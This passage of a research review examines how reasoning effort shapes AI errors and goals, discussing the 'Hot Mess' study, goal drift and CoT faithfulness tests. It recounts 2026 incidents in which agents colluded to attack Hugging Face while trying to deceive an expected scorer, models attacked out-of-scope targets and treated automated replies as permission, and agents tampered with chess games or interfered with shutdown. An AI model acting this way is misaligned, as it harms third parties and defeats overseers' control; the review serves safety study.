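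Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a good outcome. Suppose a user asks whether to admit a mistake when doing so will cost them a promotion. A model first states that its advice should encourage both achievement and benevolence, but after deliberating, it advises the user to admit the mistake. Yuan and colleagues would say the deliberation made the model more honest, while Rakshit and colleagues might say that, with the same reasoning, the model abandoned its stated aim of encouraging achievement.

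The results for Qwen3 fit this explanation. When prompted to deliberate, Qwen3 models recommended honesty more often in one study, while Qwen3-8B's replies agreed less with its stated values in the other. Different model sizes and prompts may also have contributed to the opposite results, but deliberation need not have affected the models in opposite ways.

The source of the reasoning could also matter. A model that writes four steps to follow a prompt that prescribes them may use its reasoning differently from a model that was rewarded in training for reaching correct answers. Agreement with stated values fell for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which had no such training, and rose for Gemini 3 Flash, a trained reasoning model. But it also fell for Qwen3-8B under the prescribed steps, even though that model has a trained thinking mode, so four models can't settle the question. Trained reasoning doesn't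 guarantee better choices either, since Claude Sonnet 4's answers about being switched off shifted with its own trained thinking.

The effect of extra thinking depends on the task, most clearly for performance. Extra thinking helps when the model can use it to work something out or test an idea. The counting questions left nothing more to work out, and the grades task without examples gave the model nothing to test an idea against, so the additional text gave Claude Opus 4 more chances to bring in irrelevant material.

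Studies also differ in whether they compare some thinking with none, or more thinking with less. Going from none to some often has the larger effect. In *OccuBench*, GPT-5.2 gained 27.5 points over no reasoning, while Claude Opus 4.6 gained 3.6 points over low effort. Reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash more honest, but further effort hardly did. In tests by Gema and colleagues, several models gave less desirable answers about accepting changes to their goals once they began to reason, but their answers changed little with longer reasoning. A study that only compares thinking with no thinking therefore can't show how a larger budget would affect a model that already reasons.

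For 2026 frontier models, the evidence on how effort affects performance is stronger than the evidence on how it affects choices. Sun and colleagues found that more effort doesn't reliably improve results for GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, as Kapoor and colleagues had found for older models. Sun and colleagues also found the sharp rise in looking up existing answers. The results above on honesty, stated values and survival come from models released in 2025 or earlier. They are a reason to test current models at several effort levels, but a poor basis for predicting which way more effort will shift those models' choices.

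## Whether longer reasoning makes errors consistent or erratic

Another way to look for a model's objectives is to run it repeatedly on the same task. A model that pursues a wrong objective should err in the same direction each time, because it aims at the same outcome in every run. A model without such an objective may fail just as often, so an average score can't distinguish the two, but its failures should differ from run to run.

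Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *The Hot Mess of AI* to study how reasoning models fail. Their main finding, that errors become more erratic the longer a model reasons, comes from sorting questions and runs by reasoning length. When they raised the thinking budget instead, errors mostly became slightly more consistent.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Suppose an agent tries to repair a program ten times, and one of the program's tests passes in six of the runs. Count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, so the target is 1 and the average result is 0.6. Then

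- error, the average squared distance from the target, is (6 × 0² + 4 × 1²) / 10 = 0.4
- squared bias, the squared distance of the average result from the target, is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16
- variance, the average squared distance of the results from their own average, is (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.24.

Error is the sum of squared bias and variance. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error, here 0.24 / 0.4 = 0.6. A value of 0 means the model makes the same errors in every run, and a value near 1 means almost none of its error is consistent across runs.

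The error-incoherence of 0.6 equals the pass rate. If a test passes with probability p, the error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so variance divided by error is always p. For a single pass/fail test, error-incoherence therefore gives no information beyond the pass rate, and a model that passes more often looks more erratic.

The measure becomes informative across several tests, because Hägele and colleagues add up the variances and the errors before dividing. Here is an invented example with two tests:

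| | Test 1 passes | Test 2 passes | Average | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short runs | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0 / 1 = 0 |
| Long runs | 60% | 40% | 50% | (0.24 + 0.24) / (0.4 + 0.6) = 0.48 |

The short and long runs have the same average accuracy, so the gap in error-incoherence reflects a real difference in how they fail. The short runs always fail the same test, while the long runs sometimes fail one and sometimes the other. If average accuracy had differed, that alone could have caused part of the gap, so a fair comparison needs groups with similar accuracy.

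On multiple-choice questions, a model can also vary between different wrong answers. For these, the main measure replaces squared error with the negative logarithm of the probability f that the model gives to the right answer:

average of −ln f(right) = −ln f̄(right) + average of D(f̄ ‖ f).

Here f̄ is the geometric mean of the distributions from all the runs, rescaled to sum to 1. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The first term on the right corresponds to squared bias and the second to variance. Squared error gave qualitatively similar results.

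### Models and tasks

Hägele and colleagues mainly tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open-weight Qwen3 family. They used GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU (general knowledge), SWE-bench Verified (500 software repair tasks), and questions about safety-related attitudes, such as whether the model minds being disconnected.

The study used at least 30 samples per question. For GPQA and MMLU, these came from ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, with three samples for each, so the variance there includes the effect of changing the prompt. The commercial models were also asked for a probability for every option, so they could express doubt instead of guessing. For SWE-bench, the study recorded which of a project's tests passed in each of 30 runs.

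### Longer reasoning and larger budgets

Hägele and colleagues first sorted the questions by average reasoning length. Errors were more erratic on questions with longer reasoning, and on software tasks where the agent took more actions. In Qwen3, the trend was nearly identical at every model size. Results on the safety questions were noisier, and the published plots leave out question sets without a noticeable trend.

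Questions that draw longer reasoning are also harder, as the lower accuracy on them shows. But lower accuracy alone doesn't explain the rise in error-incoherence, because on a pass/fail test a lower pass rate pushes error-incoherence down, as the arithmetic above shows. This counts against a LessWrong commenter's claim that the result is trivial because harder tasks bring more mistakes and mistakes are random. One possibility is that the few errors left on easy questions are unusually consistent. If an easy question has a wrong answer key, for instance, a good model will be marked wrong every time.

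To control for difficulty, the researchers split the runs on each question at that question's median length, then compared the shorter and longer halves across all questions. They did the same on SWE-bench using the number of actions. Average accuracy was similar in the two halves, which makes this a much fairer comparison, but the longer runs were still substantially more erratic.

Even so, longer reasoning may be a sign of erratic errors rather than their cause. For a given question, a model may have one answer, right or wrong, that it reaches quickly and repeatedly. When a run misses that answer, the model has to look for another, which takes longer and can lead to any of several answers. For some questions, a short argument may also be able to make only one answer plausible, while a long argument could do so for several.

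The budget experiment directly tests the effect of more thinking. On GPQA, larger reasoning budgets raised accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. The change was much smaller than the difference between naturally short and long runs. Hägele and colleagues suggest that larger budgets give a model more chances to backtrack and correct errors, but their check was inconclusive. In Qwen3's traces, a higher density of the word "wait" was not clearly related to error-incoherence on GPQA and was associated with more erratic errors on MMLU.

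Averaging several attempts had a clearer effect. With 320 samples per GPQA question from o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts averaged, while bias stayed the same. In the ten-run example, averaging groups of four would cut the variance from 0.24 to 0.06 and error-incoherence from 0.6 to 0.06 / 0.22, or about 0.27. An agent can't average attempts at actions it can't undo, such as deleting a file or sending an email.

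### Switching thinking on and off

A later experiment gives stronger evidence that reasoning can make errors more consistent. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with their thinking mode on and off, sampling eight answers to each of 1,171 problems. The parameters and prompts were the same in both conditions. For each problem with at least two wrong answers, he calculated the probability that two of them, picked at random, are identical:

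C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / n(n − 1),

where n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number of times the wrong answer a appears. If a model gives five wrong answers, three of them 12 and two of them 15, then C = (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (5 × 4) = 0.4. The table shows the averages for the larger model, Qwen3-32B.

| Test | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.096 | 0.193 |
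| AMC | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.590 | 0.771 |

In all five tests, the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, also repeated its wrong answers more often with thinking on. Thinking reduced the number of problems with errors, so the averages for the two modes cover different problems. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems on which both modes produced at least two errors. Thinking increased repetition in all nine comparisons with enough problems, by a median of 0.124.

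A model that answers without thinking can slip anywhere in a calculation and end up with almost any number. Thinking probably prevents many of these slips, so a larger share of the remaining errors comes from a misunderstanding that the model repeats. This would also explain why larger budgets had a small effect in the earlier study. But the trend may not continue indefinitely. Althoubi cites work by Ghosal and colleagues in which forcing a model to continue past its natural stopping point made its answers more varied and less accurate.

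The two studies are compatible. Switching thinking on made errors more consistent, and larger reasoning budgets did so slightly in most models. However, a run that is longer than usual for its question is more likely to belong to a set of runs with erratic errors. An operator could reasonably treat an unusually long run as a warning, but cutting the reasoning budget probably wouldn't make errors more predictable.

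### Larger models and a toy optimiser

Hägele and colleagues also tested whether more capable models fail more erratically. On MMLU, larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on every group of questions. Their errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions, but equally or slightly more erratic on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern. Llama 3's errors did not become more erratic with size on the hardest questions.

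The "Hot Mess" paper's abstract emphasizes that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings". RobertM (2026), in the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, called this selective, pointing out that Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the study, replied that the relationship is complex but that greater capability doesn't consistently make errors less erratic, a weaker claim that the data support.

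The study also includes a survey in which one group of people ranked 60 AI models, organisms, famous people and institutions by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. Only 11 people did the ranking, and the survey shows little beyond their impressions.

The toy optimiser is an attempt to study goal pursuit in a controlled setting. The researchers trained small transformers, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a four-dimensional bowl,

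f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b),

where b is the lowest point and the matrix A makes the bowl much steeper in some directions than in others. Each transformer read its current position as a string of digits and wrote the next step. In the test, it took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. It always chose its most probable token, so the variance came from the different starting points and not from chance.

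Larger transformers got closer to the lowest point, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. RobertM objects that the small models' bias came from a lack of ability, not from a different aim. Sohl-Dickstein answers that trends in toy systems often extrapolate to much larger ones. But even if this trend does, every training example showed the correct objective, so the experiment can't show how readily a model would learn a wrong one.

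### What variance can say about goals

Hägele and colleagues predict from these results that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will tend to look like industrial accidents, and are less likely to involve the consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal. Their argument is weakest where it links consistent errors to goals, because a model that picks the same wrong answer to a chemistry question in every run may just have learned a false fact. RobertM notes that a broken model with one fixed output would count as perfectly coherent. In the discussion of the post, one of the study's authors conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name.

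Error-incoherence can be badly misleading because it depends on the pass rate. An agent that never passes a test because it lacks the skill has an error-incoherence of 0, which is supposed to indicate systematic misalignment. An agent that deliberately sabotages one run in a thousand and passes the rest has an error-incoherence of 0.999, which is supposed to indicate random accidents. Sohl-Dickstein argues that a scheming model would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody intended. This is true if the model schemes in most of the measured runs, but not if it waits for a rare opportunity or behaves well whenever it recognizes a test.

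A consistent aim can also produce varied actions. Another commenter pointed out that the best strategy in many games is to randomize. A perfect rock-paper-scissors player chooses each move a third of the time, which would look erratic to anyone who expected one correct move. Similarly, an agent that aims to pass tests without fixing the bug might delete a test in one run and hard-code its expected output in the next. How much this affects the measured variance depends on what the researchers recorded. On SWE-bench they recorded whether each test passed, so different routes to the same result don't add variance. On the open-ended safety questions they compared the wording of the answers, so two refusals that give different arguments count as different answers.

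David Johnston defended the inference in the same discussion, arguing that a very capable model with the wrong objective should usually find the best action for that objective and take it every time. If it picked a new objective in each run, or forgot yesterday's, it would keep undoing its own work. Highly erratic errors are therefore some evidence that a model is not capably pursuing a stable wrong objective. Johnston thinks the study provides "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable AI, which seems right. Erratic systems can still be dangerous. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* points out that people often sabotage themselves and still control the fate of other species.

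Measuring how erratic a model's errors are doesn't show what caused them. *The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes* (2026) distinguishes an agent that loses track of an instruction over a long run, one that never looks for information it needs, and one that has the information and still chooses badly. The post proposes repeating the failed runs with the instruction restated just before the decision, then with an explicit way to ask for more information. Failures that persist after both changes would more likely reflect a problem with the model's values. Its author expects most failures to disappear, but gives no results.

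### Whether the 2025 results apply to later models

Hägele and colleagues did the research in summer 2025 and note that their models were at the frontier only then. Their agent tests were also short by later standards, with a limit of 250 messages and one hour per task. Because of the testing software, Sonnet 4 reasoned only before its first action on SWE-bench, so its results there reflect the number of actions more than the length of reasoning. Althoubi's study is newer, but it also covers 2025-generation models, and it tests single answers rather than agents.

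The tasks leave out a type of consistent error that may matter more in later models. Hägele and colleagues believe the training objectives behind their tasks were close to what the developers intended. They worry that when objectives differ from what developers intended, the mismatch will come to dominate the errors of capable models, so they recommend more work on reward hacking. At high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol often reads the official fix for a software task, which looks like an example of this kind of error. The evidence comes from many tasks and not from repeated runs, but a shortcut taken in three-quarters of tasks is unlikely to be erratic. Measuring error-incoherence on SWE-bench would not detect this behavior, because copying the fix makes the tests pass and so counts as a success.

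## How agents pursue an objective over many actions

An agent that fails at a long task may lack a skill it needs, or it may have the skill and not use it. An agent that breaks a rule on the way to success has adequate skills, but its aim is in doubt. Neither success rates nor error-incoherence can separate these cases. Researchers have studied unused skills with controlled tests. The most detailed evidence on rule-breaking comes from incidents and simulations in 2026.

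### Comparing a score with the skills behind it

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its capabilities and resources towards a goal it has been given. They give a model a task that combines several skills, test each skill separately, and calculate the score the model would get on the whole task if it used every skill as well as it did in the separate tests. Then

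goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (predicted score − random score),

where each score is an average over many runs and the random score is what an agent would get by acting at random. A value of 1 means that the model makes full use of its skills, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. A value above 1 would mean that the researchers had underestimated the skills.

In one task, the model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high. The model isn't told their heights, but it can measure any block any number of times. Each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, so a single measurement of an 8 cm block is typically off by 0.8 cm and the average of 16 measurements by 0.2 cm.

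The researchers first tested how well a model can measure by asking it only to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated the tower task 10,000 times. In each simulation, they added errors from that test to the true heights, picked the two blocks that now looked tallest and recorded the tower's true height.

Suppose a model builds a tower from two of five blocks. Two blocks picked at random make a 15 cm tower on average, and the two tallest make a 17.5 cm tower. If we predict from the model's measuring skill that it will build a 17 cm tower, but it builds a 16.5 cm one, its goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75. If it builds a 17 cm tower, it scores 1, even though a model that measured better could build a taller one.

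In the second task, the model knows the heights and must divide the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible. In the third, it must also build the towers, while the software replaces 20% of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserts a distracting passage from Wikipedia. The fourth is like the third, but the model has to measure the blocks first.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially on the two tasks that required measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their results were too statistically uncertain to show whether they fell short at all. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably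 take several measurements, and then started building without taking more.

Goal-directedness scores also differ from ordinary performance. No model did the third task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well as their separate skills predicted, so they scored very high. GPT-4o could build a specified tower almost perfectly when that was all it had to do, but it did no better than the other models on the full task, so it scored lower.

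The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the measure reflects something more general than skill at one puzzle. Encouragement had a limited effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it remained far below its predicted score.

### Other reasons for a shortfall

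A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model is unwilling to pursue the goal. Combining several skills may be a skill in itself, which the separate tests would miss. Everitt and colleagues found that the greater length of the combined tasks did not explain the shortfall. In the logs, the models nearly always had the right general approach. But on three of the four tasks, they needed a hint before they reliably understood that their first arrangement might not be the best.

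A model may also have learned in training to keep its answers short and finish quickly. An agent that stops measuring early could therefore be balancing the user's goal against another one, rather than lacking motivation. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and their measure covers only the goal in the prompt.

The method can also make a model look more goal-directed than it is. If the model makes little effort in the separate tests too, its predicted score will be too low. The researchers also excluded runs that didn't finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. Such runs were rare in the newer models, but some of them may have been the clearest failures to pursue the goal.

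The study gives no results for trained reasoning models. All eight models could write out some reasoning before each action, but when the researchers tried "thinking models", these often invented the environment's responses instead of waiting for them. This is a serious failure because an agent that invents a measurement has stopped gathering information. The study doesn't show whether reasoning models that avoid this failure use more of their skills.

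A later study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), took more precautions against mistaking inability for a lack of purpose. It first tested an agent's basic capabilities, then changed the agent's surroundings without changing the difficulty. These changes had little effect on the agent's behaviour, and it also coped with tasks that required an intermediate goal. Harder tasks and irrelevant objects that resembled goals did affect it. The study also looked for information about the goal in the agent's activations, as evidence separate from its behaviour.

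### Goal drift over a long run

An agent can begin with the right goal and gradually move away from it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) call this goal drift in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. They looked for it in agents whose environment presented competing goals and in agents that had already spent time on another goal as a means to their original one.

An agent told to cut a company's emissions might first have to make profitable investments to pay for the work. If it keeps maximizing profit once it has enough money, it has drifted from its original goal to what was only a means of achieving it. To tell drift from ordinary mistakes, researchers need a baseline without the competing pressure. If the agent spends 10% of its budget on the wrong goal at baseline and 35% after a long period of investing, only the extra 25 percentage points count as drift.

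All the agents tended to drift more in long runs that required them to adapt, and when the researchers applied adversarial pressure. Some agents kept to their goals much better than others. Arike and colleagues also found evidence that drift is related to pattern-matching, with agents becoming more inclined to repeat patterns in their own record as it grows. An agent that has made forty profitable investments may make another largely because its record already contains so many.

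This drift resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found in their addition task. Qwen3 models with thinking enabled didn't show self-conditioning, which is a reason to expect less drift from reasoning models. The evidence is indirect, though, because a running total has only one correct value at every turn. An agent under pressure to change goals can use its reasoning to find arguments for the change.

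*Inherited Goal Drift*, a March 2026 follow-up that builds on the first study's code, is further reason for caution. According to its subtitle, contextual pressure can undermine an agent's goals. To find out what reasoning contributes to drift, researchers would need to run the same agent on the same long task with different thinking budgets.

### Four explanations for a broken rule

The term "goal drift" applies when we know an agent's original goal and a competing one replaces it. When an agent breaks a rule in a less controlled setting, its goal is in dispute. We can compare four explanations for the violation, each of which leads us to expect different behavior from the agent.

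| Explanation | What the agent aims for | Behaviour that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuit of the stated task | The result the user asked for, by whatever means work | It stops when it has the result |
| Reward hacking learned in training | A passing score | It has the result but keeps working on how a scorer will judge it |
| Misread instructions | The task as it understands it | It keeps to the rules once they are explicit |
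| An objective of its own | Something that neither the task nor the score requires | It gives up its own success to obtain it |

The explanations can overlap. Training that rewards passing scores may also make a model more persistent at whatever task it gets, and a persistent agent may be quick to interpret an ambiguous rule in a way that lets it finish.

An early example is *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, which the non-profit Palisade Research published in February 2025. The researchers told models to win against a strong chess engine and gave them access to the computer running the game. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes tampered with the game without being prompted to. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

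The nudged models evidently could cheat, so the models differed at least partly in their propensity to do so. The two that cheated unprompted were the reasoning models, but their developers had also trained them with rewards for correct results. Such training may teach a model to look for shortcuts however long it thinks, so a comparison across models can't separate the effect of this training from that of reasoning.

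The study also doesn't show what the models were aiming for. They may have tampered because they were told to win, because they inferred from the wording that any method was allowed, or because they had learned to hack rewards. The result can be explained without assuming that the models had an objective of their own. In a later study, Palisade reported that some models also interfered with attempts to shut them down while they still had work to finish.

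### The attack on Hugging Face

In the best documented case, in July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents at once. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of text that proves success. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

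For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked on OpenAI's premises to examine the incident. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, with raw reasoning traces. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

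Many of the agents had a task they couldn't complete. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness. One agent concluded that its task was impossible and set up the main message board to ask others for help. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing it.

From a paper about the benchmark, the agents had concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained a flag in the wrong way. So instead of simply submitting these flags, they spent days looking for ways to deceive or tamper with the scorer they expected, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that work. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI used no such scorer, so the flags alone would have earned full marks.

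Some of the agents pursued this aim with considerable foresight. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger remaining budget. The newcomer then directed hundreds of others. Another agent prepared a risky experiment on the scoring process but cancelled it minutes before submitting its answer. In its trace, it estimated that the experiment would help in less than 5% of cases and might ruin its result in more than 20%. This is planning in the strict sense, since the agent chose between actions by comparing their expected results.

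Other agents joined the attack with much less of a plan. Wijk and colleagues found that they often had no clear account of how it would help them and joined on the chance of finding something useful. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack took part.

### What the agents were trying to achieve

The investigators had AI analysts label the motives that 100 agents expressed when they joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

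| Motive in the trace | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about or gaining access to the scorer | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever was available | 44 |
| Following an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Getting their target program reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The analysts classified each agent by a single main motive, with about 60% trying to understand the scorer and about 30% trying to get solutions or records. These figures are rough because the analysts were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators didn't have time to check the labels carefully. The investigators also warn that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was studying.

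The agents' behavior supports the labels, at least for the scorer. An agent that wanted only the flag could have stopped once it had one. The agents on the board continued because they expected the flag to fail a further check, so their aim is better described as getting a passing score than as completing the stated task. Their instructions had also ruled out other routes to the flag, so an agent that cared about the task as written would have reported that it was impossible.

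Misread instructions explain little of the attack itself. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators found strong evidence that agents recognized their behaviour as unintended. They found no agent that had decided the attack was part of the task. One agent wrote that the user "only authorizes target server". Another noted that the attack was out of scope, but gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reasons for continuing. Ethical doubts occasionally changed what an agent did. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher to ask for access to data. In the few transcripts where an agent considered alerting a human, it did not do so.

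The best evidence that the agents had an objective beyond their own scores is that they helped each other. Some risked or gave up their own tasks to test ideas for the group. One agent with a large budget left was reluctant to end its run for an experiment, but agreed after others urged it to, though nothing in its task required this.

These sacrifices may have a less dramatic explanation, since agents that made them often believed that the scorer would fail them anyway and that they had little to lose. One OpenAI researcher also noted that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have mistaken requests on the board for legitimate instructions. The group's shared purpose was still mostly to obtain passing scores. For example, the coordinator with the large budget lost interest in Hugging Face once its helpers found no connection to the programs in their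 test, which would be odd if breaking into systems had become a goal in itself.

Reward hacking therefore best explains what the agents were trying to achieve, though cooperation between them is also an important part of the explanation. It is less certain that they learned this behaviour in training. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, which makes a link plausible, but the investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose.

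The 700 attackers read each other's messages, shared tools and gave each other assignments, so a few early decisions influenced hundreds of later ones. Their attacks are therefore not 700 separate demonstrations of the same propensity. Most of the agents OpenAI launched never used the board. The high rate of participation among those that did shows how readily these models joined an attack already under way, but not how often one would start an attack alone.

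### When the permitted area is unclear

Misread instructions are a more plausible explanation for another 2026 incident. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, says a model cheats if it pursues its task through actions that are forbidden or outside the permitted area. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), every model AISI had tested tried to cheat at least sometimes in its cybersecurity evaluations, and GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 12.6% of tests.

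In one such evaluation, agents took what AISI calls "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organizations. According to OpenAI, the agents had to break into three simulated networks and retrieve a flag. The prompt listed those networks as in scope and several other systems as out of scope. AISI intended to permit attacks only on the simulated networks, but it gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools. Of the 19 events AISI identified, two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved models from another developer.

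A prompt that lists permitted and forbidden systems leaves it unclear whether an agent may use systems on neither list. AISI accepts that its design choices contributed somewhat to the behaviour. A gap in the instructions explains why an agent might have thought it could use outside systems, but it explains less well why agents acted maliciously towards people who had no part in the exercise. SecurityBrief UK reports AISI's view that the behaviour arose because the agent persistently pursued its assigned objective, the first of the four explanations.

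### GPT-6 Astra in simulated tests

Before OpenAI publicly released GPT-6 Astra, AISI later tested whether the model would do something similar in a simulation with its safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none.

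These rates depend on both propensity and capability, because an agent must be willing and able to complete an attack. Suppose that Astra and Sol are equally willing, and each starts an attack in 40% of runs. If Astra succeeds in 73% of its attempts and Sol in 16%, they complete attacks in about 29% and 6% of runs. The two models do differ greatly in skill. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in another AISI test, on a simulated company network with strong defences, Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol failed every time.

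The models probably differ in willingness as well as skill. AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activities more often than the older models, including steps well short of a completed attack, such as deceiving simulated developers. A proper comparison of willingness would measure how often each model starts an attack and test separately whether it could finish one. Everitt and colleagues make the same correction for building towers.

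Clearer instructions reduced the attacks but did not stop them. AISI reworded the prompt to restrict the agent explicitly to the local systems on its list, but Astra still "occasionally" completed attacks on simulated internet targets, according to Help Net Security. The ambiguity of the original instructions therefore probably explains many of the attacks, but it can't explain those that continued after the change unless Astra also misunderstood the new wording.

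Astra's requests for permission support the same conclusion. It often asked before attacking, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when its own reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. The reply was ambiguous, so some of these attacks may be honest misunderstandings. But if Astra doubted that anyone had read its request, it had little reason to treat the reply as consent. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that Astra justified attacks as harmless or not forbidden, which sounds more like it was looking for permission than failing to understand the rule.

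Of the other explanations, pursuit of the stated task fits easily, since a persistent agent will try an outside route when the permitted ones fail. Learned reward hacking fits too, but these results don't distinguish it from ordinary persistence. The Hugging Face case does, because agents there kept working on the scorer after they already had the flag. None of the reported behaviour requires Astra to have its own objective.

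AISI says the main limitation of its results is that Astra may have realised it was in a simulation. If Astra noticed that the targets were simulated, "harmless" was a reasonable description of the attack, and the model might behave better on a real network. It might also have behaved more cautiously because it suspected a test. AISI concludes only that similar behaviour is possible outside a simulation.

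OpenAI, by contrast, describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope, citing its own alignment tests, including a simulation based on internal coding tasks. Both claims could be true, because a model may overstep less often in ordinary coding work but more often in a hard cybersecurity task where an attack would help, especially if it is also better at carrying out attacks. AISI used information from earlier incidents to test for this kind of failure, so the 29.2% figure is not an estimate of how often Astra attacks anything in normal use.

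### Whether more thinking made the difference

Nobody varied the amount of thinking in these incidents, so they show what some reasoning models did over long runs, but not whether the same models would have behaved better or worse if they had thought less. The experiment by Sun and colleagues remains the closest controlled evidence. It found that raising the effort level of a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol, greatly increased how often it read the official fix for a software task. Looking up an answer is a much milder shortcut than attacking a third party, so the result is only a reason to test for such an effect in these settings.

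The Hugging Face agents had different budgets, and some ran for days, but comparing them by budget would not isolate any effect of thinking. A larger budget gave an agent more actions as well as more thinking, and so more chances to find the message board. Budget also affected the role an agent played. The board's coordinator had a large budget, while recruiters for risky experiments looked for agents with little budget left.

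## Testing whether the written reasoning names the real reasons

The account of the Hugging Face attack relies heavily on the motives that analysts found in the agents' reasoning traces. That evidence is reliable only if the traces are faithful.

Researchers test faithfulness in two main ways. In a hint test, they add a possible reason to the prompt, check that it changed the model's answer, and look for it in the trace. This can reveal an influence that is missing from the trace. In an edit test, they change the trace itself and see whether the answer changes, which can reveal written reasoning that has no influence on the answer.

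### How a hint test works

Suppose a model answers A to a multiple-choice question about anatomy. The researchers ask the question again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model now answers C, they conclude that the hint changed its answer, and they check whether the trace mentions the professor. If the model sticks to A or moves to B, they leave the case out, because there is no known influence to look for. The faithfulness rate is

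(cases where the answer moved to the hint and the trace mentions it) / (all cases where the answer moved to the hint).

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models with six types of hint. According to the summary in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Further training on rewarded answers raised these rates modestly, and then the gains levelled off. When training led models to exploit hints as a form of reward hacking, they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time, which is unsurprising if the reward depends only on the answer.

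The rates also depend on the type of hint. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) cites Anthropic figures of 60% for a hint like the professor's opinion and 0% for one that looks like leaked grading code. But METR's researchers found that such rates were sensitive to small details of how they presented the hint.

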